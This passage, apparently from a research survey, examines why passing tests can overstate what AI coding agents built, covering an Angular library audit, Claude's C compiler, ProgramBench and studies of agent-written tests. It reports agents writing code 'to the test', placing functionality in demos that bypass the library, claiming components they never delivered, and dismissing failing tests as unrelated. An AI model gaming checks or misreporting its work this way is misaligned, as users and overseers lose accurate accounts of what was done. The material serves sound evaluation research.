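The test score is the same for either design, so Ma and colleagues added an audit of the code. It covers four subsystems that have to keep track of something: selection, sorting, column resizing and grid navigation (moving around with the arrow keys). For each subsystem, the audit follows three steps:

1. Find the subsystem in the library and check whether it has a method that stores and changes the relevant information, such as which rows the user has selected. If it has none, the subsystem is *missing*.
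2. Find the demo that the tests use.
3. Count the places where the running demo calls the library's version. If there are none, that version is *unused*. Otherwise it is *in use*.

A library can draw a subsystem's controls without implementing the subsystem. In one Claude run, the library displayed the resize handle and reported how far the mouse had moved, but the code that calculated the column's width was only in the demo.

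A script applies these steps to the 12 runs with tests available and reproduces all 48 verdicts. The audit counts a library as "in use" after a single call, so it is more likely to miss a bypassed library than to wrongly report that one was bypassed.

Ma and colleagues then confirmed the verdicts by *ablation*, removing a part to see what depends on it. They emptied the body of the library's method, kept its name and types so that the program would still compile, and reran that subsystem's tests. In the GPT-5.5 run with the duplicate resize function, all 29 resize tests passed both before and after the change. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

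The Claude result shows that these 29 tests detect broken resizing. Emptying the method in GPT-5.5's version made no test fail, so its demo must have been using another working copy. Without the Claude result, another possible explanation would be that the tests were too weak to detect the problem.

The researchers emptied all 12 unused subsystems, and no test result changed. The missing subsystems had no method to empty. The researchers also emptied the grid navigation in two runs that used the library's version, which broke 15 of the 34 navigation tests in one run and 7 in the other. They didn't do the same for a working selection or sorting subsystem, so the conclusion for those two relies more on the audit, which found the duplicate code in the demos.

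Testers have for years emptied methods to find weak test suites, a form of mutation testing. This requires far fewer mutants (altered versions of the program) than changing individual instructions, according to *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021). The paper also cites a study of 19 open-source projects. In the median project, 10.1% of the methods examined could lose all their functionality without any test failing. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues found such methods in all 21 Java projects they studied for *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018).

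Those methods do run during the tests, but no test checks what they do. The unused methods in the Angular libraries didn't run at all, so measuring code coverage for the library alone would probably have revealed them, although coverage could not reveal the faulty password line in Django.

### High scores with and without a working library

The table shows the results of the three runs in each condition. The last column counts unused or missing subsystems, and a dash means the agent had not written a demo for the tests to use.

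| Agent and condition | Tests passed, of 222 | Subsystems bypassed, of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, no tests | 177, 165, 189 | –, –, – |
| Claude, tests with a caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude, tests without the caution | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5, no tests | 148, 166, 173 | –, –, – |
| GPT-5.5, tests with a caution | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, – |
| GPT-5.5, tests without the caution | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

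Without the tests, the agents wrote real libraries that lacked 33 to 74 of the tested behaviours. They checked their work with unit tests, which call individual pieces of code and don't show how the table responds to a mouse. In the run that scored 189, Claude considered testing the table in a browser but decided its unit tests covered the logic.

Every agent that ran the tests scored 221 or 222. But in seven of the 12 runs where tests were available, the demo bypassed the library for at least one subsystem. In the most extreme case, a GPT-5.5 run scored 221 with no library, only a single application file of 1,758 lines.

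The GPT-5.5 run that scored 161 is the odd result. The agent looked at the test tool's help text once, never ran the tests, and finished in about nine minutes. Its library had no demo, so the researchers supplied one to score it.

The tests clearly helped. Four Claude runs that had them scored 222 with all four subsystems in use, and no agent did nearly as well without them. Some of the improvement may have come from more work, since Claude spent 65 to 221 minutes on each run with tests and 17 to 27 minutes on each run without.

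With tests available and without the caution, GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in five of six runs and Claude in two of six. If the two agents were equally likely to do this, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 24% of the time. Leaving out the run that never used the tests lowers this to 6%. The difference may well be real, but six runs each are too few to be sure. It also reflects both the models and the instructions and tools that Copilot supplies for each.

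The agents used the library for grid navigation in 10 of the 11 runs with a demo, possibly because the task asked for navigation as *directives*, which a programmer attaches to an element on the page. It asked for selection and sorting as *services*, which hold information and have to be called. Attaching a ready-made directive may have been easier than rewriting the navigation in the demo. Ma and colleagues consider the difference in structure a possible explanation but didn't test it.

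### Packaging and self-written tests

Even the four good Claude runs left out things that a library's users and maintainers need. The three libraries Claude built without access to the tests all had the configuration file for packaging an Angular library, 10 or 11 files of unit tests, and strict type checking, which catches some mistakes before the program runs. None of its six runs with access to the tests produced the packaging file or unit tests, and only one used strict type checking.

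The missing packaging partly reflects a different choice of tools. Claude set up the project with Angular's own command-line tool in all the runs without tests, but in only one of the six runs with tests.

GPT-5.5 also wrote no tests of its own in the six runs where the researchers' tests were available. In one of those runs it never used the researchers' tests, so knowing that they existed may have been enough to stop it from writing its own. But that run was very short, and the agent might not have written any tests anyway.

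The 222 tests belonged to the researchers and were not part of the delivered code, so anyone who took over one of these libraries would have had no tests to run after changing it.

### What the agents wrote about their work

At the end of each of three GPT-5.5 runs without the caution, the agent reported that all 222 tests had passed. When the researchers later scored the runs, 222, 221 and 221 tests passed, and one unreliable test could explain the difference. The agent's descriptions of the code were less accurate than its reports of the test results.

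In the run that scored 222, the agent listed "selection/sort/sizing services" among its additions. Those services exist, but no demo page used them. A reader would naturally assume that the 222 passing tests covered them.

In one of the two runs that scored 221, the agent's final message said it had implemented a "component library". The library's only file could draw a table but could not keep track of selection, sorting or column widths. This is a false success, because the delivered files contradict the claim. In the other run, the agent listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" but had delivered only the 1,758-line application. Ma and colleagues chose these messages as illustrations, so the messages don't indicate how often agents make such claims.

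The agents' comments during the work are harder to interpret. GPT-5.5 wrote in one run that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", and it then left three subsystems out of the library. But Claude wrote about finding the "minimum implementation needed" for the tests in a run where it put all four subsystems in the library and used them. Such a comment is a reason to inspect the code, but it does not show that the agent bypassed the library.

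### How far the results support the explanation

Ma and colleagues call the pattern "building to the test". They attribute it to a lack of "validation self-awareness", the habit of choosing and running a suitable check on one's own work without being told. A competent engineer would try a component library by using it in an application, as a customer would. In their view, the agents without tests failed to do this, and those with tests relied on the tests instead of their own judgement.

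The audit and the ablation leave little doubt that the agents bypassed the library in seven runs. The cause is less certain.

One objection is that the tests never measured the library, so an agent lost nothing by putting the code elsewhere. Ma and colleagues reply that any browser test of a library needs an application, and that a demo is supposed to use the library it demonstrates. They are right that the agents broke a clear instruction, but the tests accepted work that lacked the main thing the user had requested, so the evaluation also had a gap.

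Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because a correct library would also pass every test and nobody had told the agents to aim for a high score. The usual broader definition arguably covers it, since code in the demo passed every test meant to check the library. But bypassing the library did not raise Claude's score, which was 222 either way, so a perfect score didn't show whether the library worked.

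The runs with and without tests are only partly comparable. The agents in the runs without tests did not supply a demo that the tests could use, so the researchers wrote one for each run and made it call the library, which ruled out an unused library. Only the counts of missing subsystems can be compared fairly. With tests available, 8 of 48 subsystems were missing, all from three runs. Without tests, 1 of 24 was missing.

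The unused subsystems might have been as good as those written without tests. Finding out would require connecting each library to a neutral demo and scoring it. Ma and colleagues did this for only one of the 12 runs, the one that scored 161. The experiment shows that the high scores did not measure these libraries, but it does not show that access to the tests made the libraries worse.

The researchers also found it hard to write a neutral demo. An early version of one contained navigation behaviour that the agent's library lacked, the same fault they had found in the agents' demos. Removing it lowered that run's score from 170 to 148. They estimate that the remaining errors amount to between one and eight behaviours per run, too few to explain the gap between runs with and without tests.

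The agents with tests also received a copy of the React demo, and the prompt without the caution had different working instructions and a different stopping rule. The results therefore can't show how much the caution itself helped, and Ma and colleagues don't claim that they do. They argue that running the tests, not just having access to them, triggers the behaviour, but their evidence is the single nine-minute run, in which the agent may have skipped both the tests and the demo to save effort.

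Finally, this result comes from a single task. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) found no such problem with three services, where the agent's programs were correct even though its own tests were incomplete. Tests can call a service directly, so the agent has no separate demo in which to put the required behaviour.

A related fault occurs in small bug fixes. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a Django issue about the `flush` command, which should immediately send any waiting output. The model Qwen3-Coder-30B left `flush` ineffective and instead made every `write` command send its output immediately. The official test wrote some text, called `flush`, wrote more text and then checked only whether any output had been sent, so the writes alone were enough to pass it. When Gao cleared the record of sent output after the first write and then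 called `flush`, nothing was sent.

This is one patch by a much smaller model, so we can infer little from it about how common the problem is. But it does show that passing tests can lead us to credit the wrong piece of code even when no demo is involved. Neither experiment can show whether training on test results encourages agents to write such code.

### A quick check for an unused library

The ablation would have been a quick way to catch the failure, since the full test suite took 52 seconds in one run. Sorting tests that still pass after somebody empties the library's sorting method don't test that method, and if the library has no sorting method to empty, part of it is missing.

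Searching the demo for calls to the library is even quicker, and it found the same unused subsystems. An agent that knew about this search could get past it by adding a call and ignoring the result, but emptying the method would still expose the duplicate.

A more lasting solution is for the tester to write the demo. Angular's *Creating libraries* describes how an application imports a finished library by its package name and uses only what the library makes public. The tester could build the agent's library, import it into a demo the agent had never seen, and run the same 222 tests.

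This took a lot of work in the Microsoft task because each agent could choose the names of its services, so the researchers had to write a separate demo of 1,240 to 3,392 lines for each of the six runs without tests. If the task had specified the names, one demo could have worked for all 18 runs, and code in an agent's own demo would not have counted towards its score.

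## Claude's C compiler: a 99% pass rate examined from outside

In February 2026, Anthropic published a C compiler that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had written. The compiler passed nearly all the tests used in its development. Anthropic released the source code, so compiler specialists and other programmers could test it in their own ways.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how sixteen agents, working in parallel for two weeks, wrote a C compiler in about 100,000 lines of Rust. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The compiler, called CCC, can build a bootable Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It also passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture tests", which are short programs that tend to expose compiler faults.

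### How tests steered the agents

Each agent repeatedly chose a problem, claimed it by writing a text file so that no other agent would take it, fixed it and merged the new code. No agent was in charge, and the agents found much of their work by looking at which tests failed.

Carlini, who also worked on *ImpossibleBench*, therefore put most of his effort into the tests and other feedback. He gathered existing test suites, wrote build scripts for open-source programs, watched for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes.

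Compiling the Linux kernel was hard to divide among the agents. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by using GCC as an oracle. A script compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with CCC. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in CCC's share of the files. If it failed, the script could narrow down the files causing the failure by recompiling some of CCC's share with GCC. Different agents could then work on bugs in different files.

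Carlini warns that the checker must be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". He also disclosed several limits of CCC. It relied on GCC for part of the code that starts Linux on x86 processors, because its own version exceeded 60 kB and Linux allows only 32 kB. It could not build every project, and the programs it compiled ran slower than GCC's even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, the page that accompanies the source code, says "None of it has been validated for correctness" and advises people not to use the compiler.

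That page also describes the project's own end-to-end tests. Each one compiles a C program, runs it, and compares the printed text and exit code with stored answers. The tests check for correct output only on the programs in the suite. They don't measure how fast the compiled programs run or check whether CCC rejects invalid C.

### Random programs with one right answer

A *miscompilation* occurs when a compiler accepts a valid C program but translates it into one that behaves in a way the rules of C don't allow. Soon after the release, someone reported on the project's GitHub page that CCC had miscompiled 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen, two tools that generate random C programs. The figures interested Regehr (2026), whose research group created both tools.

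*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, which assembles a random program from variables, functions, loops and arithmetic. The program ends by printing a checksum, a single number calculated from the final values of its global variables. A tester compiles the program with several compilers and compares the checksums, a form of differential testing.

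The comparison works only if the program has a single meaning. C leaves the result of some operations undefined, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer, so two correct compilers may produce different results. Csmith must generate programs that avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and don't depend on 52 choices that the C standard leaves open. It does this by analysing each program during generation and by adding safety checks that run with the program.

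Those safety checks can hide the patterns that a compiler's optimiser looks for, so YARPGen does without them. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) describes a generator that tracks the value of every variable while it writes the program. When an operation would be undefined, YARPGen replaces it with a similar, safe one. For example, negating the most negative integer would overflow, so it writes `+x` instead of `-x`.

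Established compilers have bugs too. Csmith found more than 325 in three years, and every compiler Yang and colleagues tested silently miscompiled some valid program. They concluded that fixed test suites are not enough to ensure a compiler's quality.

The compiler can pass 99% of the tests in test suites and still fail on 14% of Csmith's programs because Csmith's programs are larger. If each operation has a 0.015% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, a test with 20 operations fails 0.3% of the time, while a random program with 1,000 operations fails 14% of the time. Real failures aren't independent, but a large program still has many more chances to trigger a bug.

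### A miscompiled division

Regehr ran YARPGen and CCC together in a loop. Whenever CCC miscompiled a program, he used another tool to cut the program down while preserving the failure, typically to a few lines. One of these short programs sets a variable `a` to 3,357,492,005 and calculates `b = a / (long)3`. It should run as follows:

1. `a` is an unsigned 32-bit integer, which can hold any whole number from 0 to 4,294,967,295.
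2. `(long)3` is a signed 64-bit integer, so C converts `a` to 64 bits before dividing. Its value stays the same.
3. The division gives 1,119,164,001, after dropping the remainder. This fits in `b`, a signed 32-bit integer.
4. The program combines `b` with a 64-bit zero, which leaves the number unchanged, and prints 1119164001.

`a` is larger than 2,147,483,647, the largest signed 32-bit integer. A compiler that treats `a` as signed will read the same 32 bits as −937,475,291, and dividing that by 3 gives −312,491,763. Regehr doesn't give CCC's output for this program, but one of the bugs he found was in a shortcut for division, where CCC wrongly assumed that many unsigned 32-bit numbers would fit in the signed range. The assumption is harmless for smaller numbers, so a test with ordinary inputs can run the faulty code and still pass, as with the text password in the Django test.

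Regehr found 11 bugs, and ten of them involved confusion about whether a number was signed or how many bits it had. He considers them mostly the kind of mistake people make when they write a C compiler without reading the standard carefully. He doesn't think his group ever found a bug like these in GCC.

### Eleven fixes and 400,000 clean tests

Regehr doesn't program in Rust, so he gave each short failing program to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked it to fix the compiler bug. Codex also had the established compilers GCC and LLVM for reference. One attempt went badly wrong when the shortened program contained undefined behaviour, and Regehr discarded that attempt.

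After the 11 fixes, he ran about 200,000 new YARPGen programs overnight and found no miscompilation. He then ran about 200,000 Csmith programs and again found none, although the original version had failed on about one in seven Csmith programs. The Csmith result is more impressive because every fix had come from a YARPGen failure.

By the 3/n rule, the failure rate on each tool's programs is below about 3/200,000, or 1.5 in 100,000, at 95% confidence. This bound applies to Regehr's repaired copy, not the compiler Anthropic published.

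A result from a program generator also covers only programs like those the tool generates. As described in their papers, neither Csmith nor YARPGen generated strings or programs that request memory while running, so CCC could mishandle both without affecting either result. Csmith also left out floating-point numbers and recursion, and YARPGen left out function calls and pointer arithmetic. Livinskii and colleagues write that a generator eventually stops finding bugs because its biases keep it away from parts of the compiler, not because the compiler has no bugs left. After Csmith had apparently reached that point with GCC and LLVM, other methods still found large numbers of bugs in them.

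A testing tool can miss rare bugs even when it is capable of finding them. Livinskii and colleagues give the example of a bug that affects 1% of test programs and another that affects 0.0001%. A run of 200,000 tests would miss the rarer bug about 82% of the time.

Ordinary software can expose other faults. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler*, a satirical article with real measurements, used CCC to compile programs from SPEC CPU2017, a standard set of speed tests. One program, a version of GCC, crashed consistently on an Arm processor and completed only some of its runs on x86 processors.

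### Correct results, two hours late

A compiler can produce a program that gives the right answers but takes far too long. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports a test of SQLite, a widely used database, on 42 operations. The version compiled by GCC without optimisation took 10.3 seconds. The CCC version took 2 hours and 6 minutes, although all its query results were correct.

A single query caused almost all of this delay. It looked for rows in one table whose values did not appear in another, and took 7,432 seconds instead of 0.047. Without that query, the benchmark would have taken roughly ten times as long as with GCC. Some simple operations were hardly slower.

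*CCC vs GCC* attributes the slow query to CCC's compiled code, which moves values in and out of memory instead of keeping them in the processor's registers. It estimates that this makes each step about four times slower, that memory delays add another factor of two or three, and that the effect compounds over a billion steps. But slowdowns don't compound across steps. If every step takes 12 times as long, the whole query takes 12 times as long, not 158,000 times.

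The GCC version can't have performed a billion steps in 0.047 seconds, because each step would have taken less than one clock cycle. It must have used a much shorter method, which the CCC version probably didn't use. One possible reason is a miscompilation that changed how SQLite searched without changing the results. The benchmark compared only results and times, so it can't show whether this happened.

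The SPEC measurements better reflect the usual slowdown. Eight programs compiled with CCC lost more than 70% of their speed on average, so they took more than three times as long to run. Carlini had disclosed that the code was slow, but a test that checks only the printed output would pass in all these cases.

### An optimisation with no effect

CCC's source code includes an optimisation called common subexpression elimination. If a program calculates `(x + y) * (x + y)`, for example, the compiler should calculate `x + y` once and reuse the result. Derek Jones, who has written compilers for industry, compiled a few examples and saw in the machine code that CCC had not done this (*Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, on his blog Shape of Code, 2026).

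A compiled program gives the same output with or without the optimisation, so comparing outputs can't reveal the problem. Emptying the optimisation's code, as Ma and colleagues did with the unused library methods, would presumably not make any of those tests fail either. To find the fault, a tester has to write a program with a repeated calculation, compile it and read the compiled code. Jones (2026) points out in *An LLM generated C compiler* that this takes a very different skill from writing the optimisation.

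CCC also accepts settings for different levels of optimisation but ignores them. *CCC vs GCC* found that two of these settings produced identical files. Anthropic's page lists this among the known limitations.

### Invalid programs that CCC accepted

A compiler is itself a checker, because it should reject programs that break the rules of C. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* gave both compilers six small programs with deliberate mistakes. GCC reported an error or a warning for all six. CCC noticed a missing semicolon and an undeclared variable, but silently accepted the other four:

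- a piece of text stored in an integer variable
- a call with three arguments to a function that takes two
- a function with no return type
- two definitions of the same global variable with different values.

Jones found similar missing checks, such as for arithmetic on whole data structures, which C does not allow. But CCC handled valid but obscure examples from his book on the C standard well. He suggests that the model learned from published code, most of which compiles and so contains few such errors.

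Another explanation is the kind of tests used. Tests that check a program's output need a program that compiles, as do builds of Linux or SQLite, so a compiler that never rejected anything could still pass them. Jones notes that a free collection of tests already exists for the rules a C compiler must enforce, so this gap would have been fairly easy to close.

### Lattner's review of the design

Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM and Clang compilers, assessed CCC's source code instead of running tests (*The Claude C Compiler*, 2026). He calls CCC a "competent textbook implementation", like the early work of a strong undergraduate team, and thinks it shows real progress in AI's ability to keep a large system coherent.

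Lattner also found signs that the agents had aimed to pass tests rather than solve problems in general. Part of the optimiser rereads the assembly text CCC has already produced, where a conventional compiler would use a structured representation of the program. CCC also recovers poorly from errors in the code it reads. Lattner's most serious complaint was that CCC had some of the content of system headers, the files that declare a computer's standard functions, built in to suit its tests. He took this as a sign that it would not work well on other code.

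Within hours of the release, a user reported that CCC could not compile the "Hello world" example from its own instructions on a new installation of Fedora or Ubuntu, two common versions of Linux. The compiler did not search the right folders for two standard headers. This is an environment gap, since the example presumably worked on the computers where the agents had tested it.

The kernel build may also have depended on the setup. In *CCC vs GCC*, CCC compiled all 2,844 of the kernel's C files without an error, but the final step, linking them into one program, failed with about 40,000 errors.

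### Basic errors in a nearly correct compiler

The 99% pass rate was poor evidence that people could rely on CCC. It didn't reveal the basic arithmetic errors that random programs soon exposed, and it didn't measure speed or the handling of invalid code. Regehr writes that for people who work on production compilers, CCC "isn't even a useful prototype".

CCC needed only 11 fixes before it handled hundreds of thousands of unfamiliar programs, so the agents had not simply fitted it to its tests. Regehr stresses that this outcome was far from certain beforehand, because the design could have been so specialised for its tests that it could never handle C in general. In *SpecBench*, another agent submitted a lookup table as a C compiler. It failed every held-out test, and no small set of repairs could have made it a real compiler.

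Regehr's result counts only partly against Lattner's prediction, because the random programs mainly test arithmetic and make little use of system headers, where Lattner saw the worst problem. The pass rate was therefore a better guide to how close CCC was to working than to whether it already worked. Regehr could tell the difference only by testing CCC on programs the agents had never used.

### ProgramBench: high averages and few finished programs

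Claude Opus 4.6 is now several generations old, and a newer benchmark tests models on similar projects. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a working program and its user documentation, and asks it to write a program that behaves identically. The agent can run the original but can't read its code or use the internet. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to SQLite, the video software FFmpeg and a small C compiler.

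The tests are hidden, and the original program's behavior defines what counts as correct. Another agent ran each original on many inputs and turned the results into tests, about 770 for a typical task. The researchers discarded any test that a dummy program could pass. When they published the benchmark in May 2026, none of the nine models they tried had fully solved any task.

Vals AI's *ProgramBench* (2026) gives newer results, as of 12 October. The table lists the five models with the highest average scores, ordered by how many tasks they fully solved.

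| Model | Tasks fully solved, of 200 | Tasks with at least 95% of tests passed | Hidden tests passed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 130 | 87.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14 | 107 | 82.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 100 | 85.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6 | 92 | 85.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 5 | 82 | 83.7% |

This is rapid progress for five months, but the averages don't reliably show how many programs each model finished. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged only 1.6 percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra but solved more than three times as many tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 had the lowest average of the five models but solved the second-most tasks.

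With so many tests per task, even a very high pass rate can leave nearly every program unfinished. If each of 770 tests independently had a 99.5% chance of passing, all of them would pass only about 2% of the time. In practice, failures tend to cluster because one missing feature can cause many tests to fail. A program that passes 95% of its tests may lack one minor option or have a fundamental flaw, and the percentage alone doesn't show which.

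Yang, Lieret and colleagues acknowledge that a program that passes every test may still differ from the original on other inputs. The benchmark also doesn't measure speed or memory use, so a program could count as solved even if it ran thousands of times slower than the original.

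## Tests written by the agent that wrote the code

ProgramBench takes its expected answers from an existing program. In everyday work there is often no such program to compare with, so a coding agent writes its own tests. If the agent misunderstands the task, it can build the same mistake into both the code and the tests, and the tests will pass even though the code is wrong.

Suppose an agent doesn't know about the century rule. It writes the faulty leap-year function, here called `is_leap`, and then adds this test:

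`assert is_leap(1900) == True`

An `assert` line stops with an error if its condition is false. The agent may have worked out "True" from its mistaken rule or copied it from the function's output. Either way, the test passes, even though 1900 is one of the few years that could expose the fault. This test is worse than having no test for 1900 because it will fail when somebody corrects the function, making the correction look like a mistake.

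Copying the output is a normal way to write a regression test, which checks that later changes don't alter what a program does. But a regression test uses the program's current behaviour as the standard, so it can't reveal an existing fault.

### Writing tests after seeing the code

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how much faulty code affects the tests a model writes afterwards. The study used five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and a set of programs that gave some wrong answers. Each model wrote tests either in a conversation that already contained the faulty program or in a new one that contained only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

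In the new conversations, the models detected about 25% of the faults, compared with only 14% after seeing the code. Asking a model to reason step by step or review its tests did not make up for showing it the code. Even deliberately vague descriptions without the code worked better than the full description with the code.

The difference most likely comes from the tests' expected answers, though Konstantinou and colleagues did not measure these directly. Coverage does not explain it, since both groups of tests ran 95–99% of the lines on average. The tests written from the description alone often triggered the faults at a lower rate than the others, yet they detected more of them.

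Tests written in a new conversation still missed three-quarters of the faults. This is partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to expose, but a model may also misread the same description the same way twice.

### Building on an unnoticed error

An error that the agent's own tests miss can also spoil later work. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents develop software features in stages, using 73 tasks (263 stages in total) based on the histories of real projects. One task first asks for a function that starts a job, then for one that also waits for the job to finish, and then for file uploads. Hidden tests check the code after every stage, but the agent never learns the results and builds the next stage on its own earlier code.

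The agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time but completed the whole feature only 28.5% of the time. For Claude Opus 5.5, the best of them, the figures were 83.6% and 49.3%.

A pass on the agents' own tests was very weak evidence that their code was correct. These tests were passing at the end of 73.8% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages. These figures imply that the agents' own tests were passing at the end of about 77% of the stages that passed the hidden tests and 70% of those that failed them.

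It was much more useful to know whether the previous stage had failed:

| Previous stage | All stages that passed the hidden tests | Stages that passed the hidden tests when the agent's own tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

Repeated failures on harder features could explain some of this gap. But when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, those that had passed the previous stage succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 29.0% for those that had failed it.

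A later stage often calls functions from an earlier one, so a mistake in the first can break the second. Three AI models read the transcripts to find the cause of each failure, and a majority of them judged that an inherited error wholly or partly caused 72.9% of the failures in later stages. The agents rarely went back to test earlier stages, and in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure they never noticed the earlier error. (One of the researchers checked 60 of the verdicts on whether an agent had noticed and agreed with 56.) Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so the main difficulty was finding the error rather than fixing it.

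Overly strict hidden tests could produce similar figures, so the researchers looked for them. In 239 stages, the hidden tests failed even though the agent had tested every acceptance criterion, its tests had passed and the previous stage had not failed. In a sample of 60 of these stages, the specification stated the violated requirement in 34 and implied it in 12, and the existing code implied it in the other 14. The most common cause across the 239 stages was faulty logic or a misread specification, so a test can cover the right criterion and still require the wrong answer.

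### Failing tests that agents dismissed

Agents ended 367 stages with a failing test. In 321 of them (87.5%), the agent wrote that the failure was unrelated to its change or had existed beforehand. Agents could have checked this by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but they did so in only 23 of the 321.

The excuse is plausible because real projects do contain tests that fail for unrelated reasons, and a test the agent wrote may itself be wrong. Of the stages that ended with a failing test, 45.2% passed the hidden tests. But after the first stage, the starting code includes the agent's own work, so a failure that predates the current stage can still be the agent's mistake.

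### Running a faulty line without checking the result

Tests can be weak even when the agent has no faulty code to copy from. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) hid the code and asked agents to write tests from the requirements of eight open-source projects. They ran each test on the finished software and on mutants (copies with one small deliberate fault). To match the developers' test for the same requirement, the agent's test had to pass on the finished software and fail on every mutant that the developers' test failed on.

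OpenAI's Codex agent, running the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, wrote a passing test for 82.8% of the requirements, the most of any configuration, but matched the developers' test for only 33.8%. A match required killing every relevant mutant, which is a strict standard, and the agent's passing tests killed 91% of them on average. But even if killing 95% had been enough, it would have succeeded on only 53.9% of the requirements.

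Among its passing tests that missed some mutants, 77.9% ran a mutated line and still passed, while the other 22.1% missed only mutants on lines they never ran. Code coverage would not reveal the first weakness, as with the password line in Django.

In one project, a software kit for the Algorand blockchain, some requirements mention only a few fields of a server's response, while the developers' tests compare the whole response. An agent's test that checks only the mentioned fields still runs the code that fills in the others, but can't detect faults in those other fields. Nine of the 320 passing tests for these requirements matched the developers' tests.

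This is partly because the requirements left out information. When the researchers rewrote 17 of them to say that the whole response must match, the number of matching tests from Codex with GPT-6 Luna rose from 2 to 14. But in 120 of the 200 weak tests they examined, the missing information was in files the agent could read. Using a more expensive model didn't help. GPT-6 Sol cost nearly five times as much per test as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and matched the developers on 31.3% of requirements.

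### What exposed 127 defects in an operating system

Monperrus (2026), in *TinyMonOS*, describes a small operating system that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote, along with the compiler, assembler and linker that build it. (An assembler turns written processor instructions into machine code, and a linker joins the pieces into one program.) AI annotators went through the transcript and listed every defect the agent had encountered, with a quotation as evidence. They found 127, of which 113 were in the system itself, 12 in the tests and related scripts, and 2 in the environment. This is how the 113 came to light:

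| What exposed the defect | Defects |
|---|---|
| Building the software | 40 |
| The agent reading its own code | 34 |
| Automatic checks of the whole system | 18 |
| Small tests of the compiler, assembler and linker | 11 |
| Running something by hand | 6 |
| Looking at a screenshot | 4 |

The list includes only defects that something exposed, so it can't show how many remain. It also comes from a single project.

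Of the 113 defects, 45 produced no error message. For example, the compiler confused the code for a backspace with the letter b, so every b that a user typed deleted a character. A test that only checked for crashes would have passed, but a test that entered the command `build` and compared the screen text with the expected text found `uild` instead.

Another defect was in the assembler, which dropped a constant from a multiplication instruction. Programs used that instruction to calculate where each item of an array belongs in memory. The agent had a test for this kind of memory access, but the test passed because it used the same wrong positions to write and read the arrays. If an item belonged at position 12 but the program calculated 9, it would write the item at position 9, later look for it there, and find the right value.

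The agent found the fault only when one of its programs had to read `argv`, the list of words a user types to start a program. The Linux kernel had written that list in the correct positions, but the agent's program looked in the wrong ones and could not open its input file. The agent fixed the assembler but never strengthened the test that had missed the fault.

The agent's compiler also had to compile its own source code twice and produce identical files. This test is demanding and needs no list of right answers, but it too checks only for consistency. A compiler could pass it while mistranslating something that appears only in the operating system, so Monperrus recommends starting and using the whole system as well.

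Some of the 12 defects in the tests and scripts hid failures. The test runner silently skipped one program because nobody had recorded its expected result, and some of the agent's commands printed "IDENTICAL" after an earlier step had failed.

### Claiming more than the check supports

An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from a sound test. In one of Gao's experiments, two models read records of test runs and reported what had happened and what it established. They delivered 122 of the 128 reports, all with the correct verdict. But 16 misstated facts about the run, and another 11 claimed more than the test had covered, which left 95 fully sound reports.

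In another experiment, the model Devstral Small 2 tried to fix a bug in Django. Its edit to a function that runs commands used a name it had not imported. Django's test runner calls the same function as it starts, so the runner crashed before reaching either of the two requested tests. The model still reported that it had fixed the bug. Gao then started the runner with the original function and restored the model's version just before the tests ran. Both tests failed.

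Gao also describes five cases in which an agent's script tested a simulated version of part of the project. These scripts passed with the agent's patch, but they also passed on the unfixed code. Two of the agents chose to submit their patches after their scripts passed. He selected his tasks to study particular mechanisms and ran his own repair experiments on small models, so these results don't show how common such mistakes are.

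### When self-written tests help

Self-written tests are most useful for fixing a bug if they fail before the change and pass afterwards, like SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests. To find out how often agents have such evidence, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, recorded GPT-5.6 Sol's passing checks on 110 bug-fixing tasks and reran each one on the original code. Of the checks they could compare, 46.0% also passed on the original code, so those passes were no evidence that the agent had fixed the bug. In 23.8% of ordinary runs, the agent submitted its patch with no better evidence than this.

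Telling the agent whether each check also passed on the old code lowered that share to 13.6%, compared with 21.4% for a general reminder to consider what the check covered. This feedback gave users better evidence about the patches, but the agent fixed about the same share of bugs in both cases (66.8% and 66.0%).

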